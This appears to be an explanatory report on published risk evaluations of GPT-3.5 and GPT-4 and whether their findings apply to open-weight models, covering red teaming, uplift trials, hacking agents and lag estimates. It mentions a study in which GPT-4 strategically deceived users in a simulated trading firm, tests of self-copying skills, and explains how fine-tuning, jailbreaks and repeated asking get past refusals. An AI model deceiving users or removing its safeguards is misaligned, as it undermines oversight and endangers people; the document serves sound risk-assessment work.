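# Published risk evaluations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and whether their findings transfer to open-weight models

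## GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and how their risks were tested

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and they powered ChatGPT in its first years. Through much of 2023 and 2024, they were also the usual subjects of risk evaluations, which test whether a model can cause or assist a specific harm, or how readily it does so. Researchers tested whether GPT-4 could help someone plan a biological attack, break into a website, write a convincing fraudulent email or copy itself to another computer. OpenAI kept both models on machines it controlled or rented, so outsiders had to test them through its services and on its terms. Anyone can now download models of similar ability, alter them and run them in private, and it is unclear which of the older findings apply to these models.

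### Weights and services

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that the model's design and the data behind it also matter, but for practical purposes anyone with the weights and enough computing power has the model.

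Many developers keep that file to themselves and sell access to the model. Customers type into a chat window or have a program send requests to an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one piece of software calls on another). The model runs on the developer's machines and returns an answer, so customers never handle the weights. The developer can monitor traffic, block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. A model offered only in this way is called a closed model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, even if its training data and code stay private.

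Closed models usually have two layers of safeguards. The first is refusal training, which changes the model's weights. According to OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model towards the answers people preferred, including refusals of inappropriate requests. The second layer is separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs and warns about or blocks unsafe content. OpenAI used its Moderation API for this and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content.

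Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, because the filters are not part of the weights file. Refusal training is part of the file, but fine-tuning can undo it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour or add a skill, and it costs far less than building a model from scratch. The holder can also compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, or merge it with others. None of this happens on the developer's machines, and the developer cannot take the file back. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model in 2023 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) group such differences between open and closed models into five properties of open models.

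The contrast between closed and open-weight models is sometimes only one of degree. Customers can sometimes get around a closed model's refusals with a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak"), and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which NTIA lists as another way around safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI allowed fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 by January 2024, within limits it set. Even so, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that safe behaviour observed under restricted access cannot be assumed to persist once the weights are public. This applies to every study described below. They added in a footnote that testers rarely see the full range of a closed model's behaviour either.

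### The two models

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on November 30, 2022. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Developers could build on gpt-3.5-turbo from March 1, 2023, and GPT-4 followed on March 14, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a community-run tracker. Before GPT-4 launched, OpenAI gave access to testers it had chosen. After launch, developers had to request API access until July 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced access for all paying API customers.

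The name "GPT-4" covers several models. OpenAI issued dated versions, or snapshots, so that customers could keep a model's behaviour steady, and the digits in a snapshot's name usually give the month and day. In November 2023 it added GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page describes as a cheaper and better GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo could also take in about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, compared with roughly 8,000 for the original. The shutdown dates below come from successive editions of *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models.

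| Snapshot | Dates from | Shut down in the API |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | September 13, 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | November 2023 | September 28, 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | January 2024 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (first GPT-4 Turbo) | November 2023 | March 26 or October 23, 2026 (OpenAI lists both) |
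| gpt-4-0125-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | January 2024 | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | April 2024 | October 23, 2026 |

It matters which snapshot a study tested, because behaviour and knowledge changed from one to the next. Microsoft's *gpt-4* catalogue page, which covers the same models sold through its own cloud, puts the end of the training data at September 2021 for the two original GPT-4 snapshots, April 2023 for the first Turbo and December 2023 for the Turbo of April 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page gives December 2023 for plain GPT-4 too, which cannot be right for a snapshot fixed in June of that year. The cutoff date affects how to interpret a test of whether a model can exploit a newly discovered software flaw, because the training data may have included a description of the flaw.

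It may also be unclear which model was tested in studies that used ChatGPT. In *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant claimed that the "GPT-4" offered in ChatGPT had been some form of GPT-4 Turbo since November 2023. The claim rests only on that user's word, but a researcher who used ChatGPT and recorded only "GPT-4" would have trouble ruling it out.

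OpenAI no longer generally offers either model. It retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, and the last API snapshots of both models were retired on October 23, 2026, according to endoflife.date. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), an article in the Brazilian trade press, gives the same date for gpt-4-0613 and GPT-4 Turbo. Some later related models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are due to be retired on January 14, 2027. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but it has never published the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The open-weight models it released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were new models.

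The retirement of closed models makes them harder to compare with open ones. Researchers can still download an open-weight model from 2023 and test it again with better methods, but for GPT-4 most of them have only the results published at the time. Kapoor and colleagues argued in early 2024 that retiring closed models undermined the reproducibility of research.

Many researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the obvious candidate for a worst case. OpenAI called it its most capable model in July 2023, and most open-weight models that year were weaker. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also easy to test, since researchers needed only an account and no special hardware. GPT-3.5 was cheap as well; Willison's *OpenAI*, a blog note on its API launch, put its price at a tenth of its predecessor's. And because the public was already using ChatGPT, findings about these two models applied to technology that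 millions of people used. OpenAI has since released the GPT-5 series and, on November 17, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, so a GPT-4 result describes a model two numbered generations behind the company's newest.

### How researchers tested them

In **expert red teaming**, specialists probe a model as an adversary would, choosing their own questions, following up on promising answers and reporting what they managed to get. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk for the GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards published with the model in March 2023. Red teaming can establish that a dangerous output is possible, and a specialist may spot a subtly useful answer that an automatic scorer would miss. It cannot reliably measure how often such outputs occur, because the prompts are not drawn from a defined population. If the experts find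 nothing, they may have run out of time or ideas. A single researcher can also demonstrate that a harmful use is possible. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised deceptive emails aimed at British members of parliament.

A fixed question set, or benchmark, lacks that flexibility but produces numerical results. The researcher gives every model the same prompts and scores the answers by one rule, often automatically. Wang, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2023) built *DecodingTrust* this way, with separate sets of prompts for toxicity, stereotyping, privacy and other matters. The result is a rate, such as the number of toxic completions per hundred. Another team can run the identical prompts on an open-weight model years later, which makes this the easiest kind of finding to check for transfer. But a benchmark measures only answers,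 so a model may score well on questions about laboratory technique and still be of little help to someone working in a lab. Scores can also be inflated if the model saw the questions during training, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as a threat to the basic validity of evaluations.

Measuring a model's uplift, or how much it adds to what people can already do, requires human participants and a control group. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, usually giving both groups internet access, and compare the results. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, Patwardhan, Liu, Markov and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had teams plan attacks for *The Operational Risks of AI in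 Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The same design can measure influence on people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier, Vishwanath and colleagues (2023) sent participants emails written with and without GPT-4 and counted clicks. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2024) had people debate either another person or GPT-4.

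The weakness of these trials is their small size. With 25 people using a model and 25 working without it, a conventional significance test (two-sided, at the 5 per cent level) has a four-in-five chance of detecting the uplift only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. That is a large effect by the usual conventions. A smaller uplift might still matter a great deal if the task is making a pathogen, but the trial will more often than not find no detectable difference. A trial also tests people with the model as they received it, including its refusals, unless the developer supplies a version that answers everything.

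The remaining method, the agent test, automates most of the work. A controlling program gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* tested GPT-4 on deliberately vulnerable websites, and *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* tested it on publicly disclosed software flaws (both by Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2023) looked for the skills a model would need to acquire resources and copy itself. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) placed GPT-4 in a simulated trading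 firm.

Success in such a test is often easy to verify, because researchers can check whether the break-in worked. Failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the researchers may have done too little to elicit it through prompts, tools, time or further training. Elicitation is also where someone with open weights has the most room to go beyond what the original researchers tried.

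### The main studies

A dated name in the table identifies one frozen snapshot; a plain "GPT-4" identifies only the family.

| Study | Date | Model tested | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 system card | March 2023 | GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch (internal versions) | Expert red teaming, with some question sets and agent tests |
| Hazell | May 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Demonstration by the author |
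| *DecodingTrust* | June 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, gpt-4-0314 | Fixed question sets |
| Kinniment and colleagues | August 2023 | GPT-4, and Claude from the company Anthropic | Agent test |
| Heiding and colleagues | August 2023 | GPT-4 | Human trial with control group |
| Scheurer and colleagues | November 2023 | GPT-4 | Agent test in a simulation |
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | January 2024 | **Hidden:** two unnamed models | Human trial with control group |
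| Patwardhan and colleagues (OpenAI) | January 2024 | GPT-4, including a research-only version without refusals | Human trial with control group |
| Fang and colleagues, websites | February 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models | Agent test |
| Salvi and colleagues | March 2024 | GPT-4 | Human trial with control group |
| Fang and colleagues, disclosed flaws | April 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models | Agent test |

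Because RAND withheld the names of the models it tested, outsiders cannot match its result to a particular snapshot or choose an open-weight model of equal ability for comparison. Readers often take the trial as evidence about GPT-4-class systems, which is plausible given its date. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, also withheld model names in its *Advanced AI evaluations* update of May 2024, which referred to five models by colour.

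## What must hold for a closed-model finding to apply to open weights

A finding about GPT-4 applies to an open-weight model only if none of the differences between the two would have changed the result. Kapoor and colleagues describe five properties of open models, which are a convenient list of differences to check.

### What sets open models apart

The first property is broader access. A developer can limit who may download a model, but such limits are hard to enforce. Meta offered LLaMA 1 only to approved researchers in early 2023, and by March copies were circulating freely. Lack of expertise and the price of computing still keep some people out. The second property is customisability. People who have the weights can fine-tune the model, prune it (remove parts that contribute little) or quantise it (store each weight less precisely to save memory). Third, people can run the model on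 their own machines without sending data to anyone, which suits hospitals and banks, but also people who want to hide what they are doing. Fourth, the developer cannot recall the weights. Fifth, the developer cannot monitor their use, except sometimes through other companies. Many users rent open models from specialised hosting companies, which know what model they are running and could work with its developer to watch for misuse.

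Of these properties, customisability has the most direct effect on what a model can do. The others mostly affect how many people can use it, for how long, and whether anyone notices. A study can account for customisability by testing altered versions of a model, but testing a model's answers can't measure the effects of the other properties.

Nor do the properties establish how much harm a release would add. Kapoor and colleagues call that addition the marginal risk, and they measure it against closed models and older technology such as web search. Their framework for assessing it has six steps:

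1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk already exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for security flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model, and they doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell an attacker's request from a defender's. They concluded the opposite about sexual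 images of real people made without their consent. People were already fine-tuning open image models to depict specific individuals, victims had suffered clear harm, and effective defences seemed hard to find.

The low-risk verdict on security flaws dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which looks less certain now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Writing an attack from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but it still lets attackers target people who are waiting for the update.

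Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven published analyses against their framework, one each on spear phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. They found six of the seven incomplete. They added that this does not make the six analyses wrong, but the six are not enough on their own to show that open models increase the risk to society. Nor does their incompleteness show that open models are safe, since a missing step leaves the size of the marginal risk unknown. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

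Researchers have already used evidence from closed models in the debate about open ones. Hazell's spear-phishing analysis, one of the set of seven, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Kapoor and colleagues questioned how much open language models add to biological risk, they cited the RAND and OpenAI trials in a footnote as evidence that language models do not significantly increase access to the necessary information compared with the internet, but applying those trials to open models requires a separate argument.

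### Four conditions

A study's conclusion about a closed model could fail to apply to an open-weight model in four ways, so there are four conditions to check.

The open model must have similar ability in the domain the study tested. A phishing result applies only if the open model writes emails as convincing as the closed model's, and a hacking result applies only if it is as good at hacking. General test scores are only indirect evidence of these abilities.

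The result must also not depend on safeguards that a user could remove. With open weights, these include both external filters and refusal training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A finding that GPT-4 refused to help with something dangerous describes the model as OpenAI served it.

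Third, the closed-model study must have elicited the model's capabilities as strongly as a user with the weights could. Besides removing refusals, such a user can train the model on specialist material, connect it to tools, or run it thousands of times and keep the best answer. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning and other modifications brought out harmful capabilities even in models that were relatively safe as released. They therefore want developers to test open models under realistic tampering, as OpenAI attempted with its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Several of the experiments they cite used fine-tuning services for closed models, so a closed-model study can partly meet this condition.

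How much elicitation is enough depends on the user. A hobbyist with one graphics card can try far less than a government laboratory, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues want every analysis to begin by specifying the attacker and their resources.

Finally, the baseline must not have changed. Many studies report a difference, such as how much better people did with the model than without it, or how a machine-written email compared with a human-written one. The same model adds less if unaided people get better at the task, perhaps because search engines have improved, and it may add more if defences weaken. Even at a single moment, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact by choosing different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open language model that produces accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. This sounds alarming on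 its own, but not when compared with the public internet, which has the same information. People disagree about whether the baseline should also include earlier open models.

A finding from a study that only measures what a model can do, with no comparison group, can apply to open-weight models even if the fourth condition doesn't hold. But the baseline matters when someone uses the finding to argue that a release adds risk.

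### Why null results are harder to transfer

The conditions do not weigh equally on all findings. A little notation makes the reason clear. Write R(m, s) for the result that model m achieves in setting s, for example the share of dangerous questions it answers correctly. The setting covers the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the safeguards and any further training. Let S be the set of all settings that a particular user could arrange with the weights in hand. The worst case for that user is the highest result anywhere in the set:

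W(m) = the maximum of R(m, s) over all s in S

A study tries one setting, s₀, or at most a handful. As long as s₀ is among the settings the user could arrange,

R(m, s₀) ≤ W(m)

because the maximum of a set cannot be smaller than one of its members. The test result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. Running the same test more carefully makes the bound more precise, but never turns it into an upper bound.

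Suppose the ability becomes worrying at some threshold t. If a study finds R(m, s₀) ≥ t, then W(m) ≥ t as well, since a better-equipped user can only do more. A result below t leaves open whether the worst case reaches the threshold. To rule out the danger, researchers must also argue that the gap between the tested setting and the worst case is small, as the condition on elicitation requires.

The same reasoning applies when moving from a closed model c to an open model o. Suppose the open model, in the tested setting, falls short of the closed one by at most some amount d. Then

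W(o) ≥ R(o, s₀) ≥ R(c, s₀) − d

So if the closed model cleared the threshold by more than d, the open model can clear it too. A null result does not carry over. Even if the two models were identical, the closed model's failure in a single setting would not show what the open model could do after months of modification. Null results also become less reliable over time. People keep inventing new elicitation methods, and because nobody can recall an open model's weights, they can apply methods from 2026 to a model from 2024.

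The argument has limits. A measured success may be partly luck, especially in a small study. If the study used a tool or an internal version that only the developer has, s₀ lies outside S and the lower bound no longer applies. Uplift studies measure R(m, s) − B, where B is how well people do without the model, so a rise in B can eliminate an uplift that the study correctly found. The maximum is the right quantity only when someone is trying to cause harm. If the concern is that a model will insult or stereotype ordinary users, its behaviour in ordinary settings matters more than the worst output an expert could get from it.

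An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A tester sends a closed model 100 dangerous requests. The model refuses 90 of them and answers 10, and 6 of the answers are correct, so it scores 6 per cent. An open model with the same knowledge and the same refusals also scores 6 per cent as released. Someone then fine-tunes away the refusals. The model now answers all 100 requests, and if it is still right 60 per cent of the time, it scores 60 per cent. In general,

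score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when the model answers

which gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 before the alteration and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 after it.

The jump to 60 per cent is based on the assumption that the fine-tuning did no damage and that the refused questions were no harder than the answered ones. If the model would have got only a third of the refused questions right, it would score 36 per cent without refusals, still six times the original figure.

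A second model might answer every request and get only 6 right. It would also score 6 per cent, but disabling its safeguards would change nothing because it had not refused any requests. Since two models with the same score can have very different worst cases, a study is far more useful for judging open weights if it reports refusals and wrong answers separately.

Persistence can narrow the gap even for a closed model. If each refusal in the example were independent, asking the same question ten times would produce at least one answer about 65 per cent of the time. Real refusals are more consistent, and a developer may notice someone who keeps asking.

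### When a closed result overstates the risk

A closed-model finding can also make open weights look more dangerous than they are. One reason is that running an open model privately requires owning or renting enough memory to hold it, while anyone with an account can use a closed model from a cheap laptop. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, plus some working space. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and about 200 at half a byte, while a top gaming card has 32. A small-time fraudster who could have used GPT-4 in a browser therefore had no easy way to run Llama 3.1-405B in private.

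A fraudster whose computer lacks the memory to run the model can rent it from a hosting company, but then a business again knows which model the customer is using and can close the account. The fraudster also gives up some of the privacy that made open weights attractive.

A closed service may also include tools that the developer maintains, such as web search, code execution and document reading, which don't come in the weights file. A capable programmer can build substitutes, but a user without that skill may be unable to recreate the setting in which the closed model succeeded, in which case the study's result is no longer a lower bound for that user.

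The open model may also be worse at the task. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models generally lack the logs and user feedback that closed developers use to improve theirs. Some developers also remove material on dangerous subjects from the training data. How much this matters depends on how much less capable open models are than closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

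The best-known estimates of the lag use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which Epoch AI fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks and gives each AI model a single score. The points have no natural unit. For a sense of scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. These are scores from the May 2026 edition, with their confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | Weights | ECI | Interval |
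|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March snapshot) | March 2023 | Closed | 126.0 | 121.5–134.0 |
| GPT-4 (June snapshot) | June 2023 | Closed | 121.8 | 119.1–125.7 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | Open | 113.1 | 109.1–116.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November snapshot) | November 2023 | Closed | 117.9 | 110.2–122.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Open | 117.7 | 114.6–121.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January snapshot) | January 2024 | Closed | 114.2 | 106.0–118.3 |
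| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | Open | 122.7 | 120.5–126.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | Open | 124.4 | 120.7–128.7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Open | 129.1 | 126.5–133.6 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | Open | 131.2 | 128.0–135.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | Open | 131.1 | 127.5–136.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Open models caught up with GPT-3.5 in the second half of 2023. The exact date depends on which GPT-3.5 snapshot is used and how large a gap one is willing to ignore. Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July, scores about one point below the January 2024 snapshot but almost five below the November one. Yi-34B, released in November by the Chinese company 01.AI, is within half a point of the November snapshot, and Mixtral 8x7B, released in December, is within a fifth of a point.

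Open-weight models took longer to match GPT-4. In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI counted the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up after about 14 months. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, but Epoch treats a difference that is not statistically significant, as this one was not, as parity. Under a stricter standard that requires a higher score, Llama 3.1-405B passed the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 16 months after GPT-4's release, and Llama 3-70B passed the June snapshot in April 2024.

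WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gives a similar date. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model, again Llama 3.1-405B, to match GPT-4's performance on it. Neither comparison fixes the date to the month, since the interval for the March snapshot of GPT-4 alone is more than 12 points wide.

The main older risk studies appeared between March 2023 and April 2024, and for almost all of that time researchers had no open model as capable as GPT-4 to compare it with. If an open model did worse in one of those studies, the most likely reason is that it was a weaker model, and its open weights may have played no part.

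### The lag in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by four months on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the highest-scoring open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time between that date and the day being measured.

To decide what counted as "significantly better", Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This rule is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher. The gap on an average day was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

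The October 2025 analysis found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. That average covers all levels of ability, so it can be this short even though open models took 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. At other times the gap closed completely. According to Epoch, Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

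Other estimates vary with the tests and the definition of catching up. Casper and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give 6 to 12 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a June 2026 calculation using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. It also notes that the best closed model at the time scored well above both, at 60 points against 51. The lag measures how recently closed models were at the open model's level, not how long open models will take to reach the current best.

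Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their most capable models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

For findings about GPT-4, though, a few months either way hardly matter. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about 26 points more than the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and slightly more than GPT-5. If GPT-4 could do something dangerous, there is good reason to expect that a model this far ahead can too, unless it is unusually weak in that domain. But GPT-4's failure at a dangerous task is very weak evidence that Kimi K2.6 would also fail, because the newer model is too capable to meet the condition of similar ability.

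### What a GPT-4-level model needs now

The hardware obstacle has shrunk too. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3 27B both score above GPT-4 on the index. At one byte per weight, Phi-4's roughly 14 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes and Gemma's 27 billion take up about 27, so either model can fit on a single gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Phi-4 came out less than half a year after Llama 3.1-405B, which a small-time fraudster could not easily have run at home.

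In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. By that estimate, gaming computers had been able to run models at GPT-4's level for some time.

Epoch adds that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Some results in the index raise this suspicion. Microsoft's phi-3-small, with only 7.4 billion weights, scores within half a point of the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. By Epoch's estimates, Phi-4 beats GPT-4 with about one twenty-third of the training computation. Better data and methods surely account for part of that. But a small model has less room for obscure facts, which someone planning a biological attack may want most. Quantising a model to fit a cheaper card can also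 reduce its ability somewhat, so its published score may not describe the version people run at home.

### Equal averages, unequal skills

Two models with the same average score may have very different strengths if one is better at programming and the other at biology. Epoch AI's average lag is four months, but it lists a lag of six to seven months on its index of cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning in September. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

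In biology, a developer can create such a difference on purpose. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers filtered the training data and greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. In one, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Unlike a filter that checks a model's answers, this safeguard stays in place when someone downloads the weights, because the model never learned the material.

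Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that it works best when developers remove material on an entire scientific field, and less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for very narrow topics. It is unclear whether filtering can help with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A determined user can also try to train the model on the material that was removed. Casper and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive.

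For hacking, the longer lag hardly affects comparisons with GPT-4, because a model seven months behind the closed frontier of late 2026 is still far ahead of anything from 2023. The lag matters more for the open models of 2024, which had only just caught up with GPT-4 on average and could easily have been behind in a particular skill. Biology is harder to judge from general scores in any year. An open model whose developer thoroughly filtered its training data could outscore GPT-4 on the index and still know less about dangerous pathogens, and only a test of biological knowledge would reveal the gap.

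## The GPT-4 system card and its refusal rates

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT-4's risks when it released the model in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a whole and covers risk briefly, while the attached *GPT-4 System Card* devotes about 30 pages to risk. Some of the findings concern what an early version of GPT-4 could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, and others concern how often the launched version refused to help. The two kinds of finding need separate treatment because fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

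### The testers and the two versions

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose areas where earlier models had shown risks or where user interest was growing. The experts tested the model in rounds, and OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards between rounds.

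OpenAI acknowledged that the group was skewed. Most members had advanced degrees or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably biased the group towards the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. A chemist may also get more out of a model than a beginner would know to ask for.

The system card compares two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions and given it few safeguards. GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public, had further training to make it helpful and harmless. The outside experts used early versions of GPT-4 and precursors of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch itself on March 10, four days before the release. The system card leaves out the base model, which had only the initial training on text, because the experts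 had found it hard to use.

GPT-4-early resembles a helpful-only model, but it still refused some requests. A helpful-only model answers harmful requests so that testers can measure its ability without safeguards. In examples from the technical report, an early GPT-4 gave a general overview when asked how to make a bomb but declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version refused the first request and answered the second. When the experts failed to get something from the early model, the cause may therefore sometimes have been a refusal rather than a lack of ability.

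### What the experts got out of GPT-4

To assess risks from weapons of mass destruction, the testers put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They completed their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts. People without formal scientific training would benefit most.

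The model also gave many answers that were too vague to use or contained errors that would have delayed an attacker, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model, and OpenAI noted that an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment, which are often difficult to obtain. The system card does not state the number of questions or report a control group, so the hours saved are an observation by experts rather than an estimate of uplift.

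In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code fit in its context window. It did poorly at turning a flaw into a working attack, and it was less effective than existing tools at finding new flaws. It was better at writing messages to deceive people. Given background on a target, it drafted realistic messages, and one tester used it to write tailored emails to a company's employees. It was little help in finding targets or adding recent facts to the messages. Testers also found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, but its factual errors made it less useful where reliability mattered.

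One tester connected GPT-4 to search and chemistry tools. With them, it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to find alternatives to a dangerous compound. This was a single demonstration, but it showed that GPT-4 could do more with tools than through conversation alone.

OpenAI said that it chose its printed examples to illustrate particular harms, so they cannot show how common such answers were. It also often wrote "GPT-4" without specifying a version, and said that its discussion of risks would often refer to GPT-4-early, so it is unclear which version some findings describe.

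### How often the launched model refused

OpenAI first taught GPT-4 what to refuse with the method it had used for ChatGPT, but the model still answered some harmful requests and became too cautious about some harmless ones. OpenAI then had a copy of GPT-4 classify each answer according to written rules, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful answer. It used these classifications to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permissible ones that were as similar as possible, to teach the model where the boundary lay.

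The published results compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5:

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content | 82 per cent lower than GPT-3.5 |
| Responses to sensitive requests, such as medical advice and self-harm, that follow OpenAI's policies | 29 per cent more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.73 per cent of the time, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5 |

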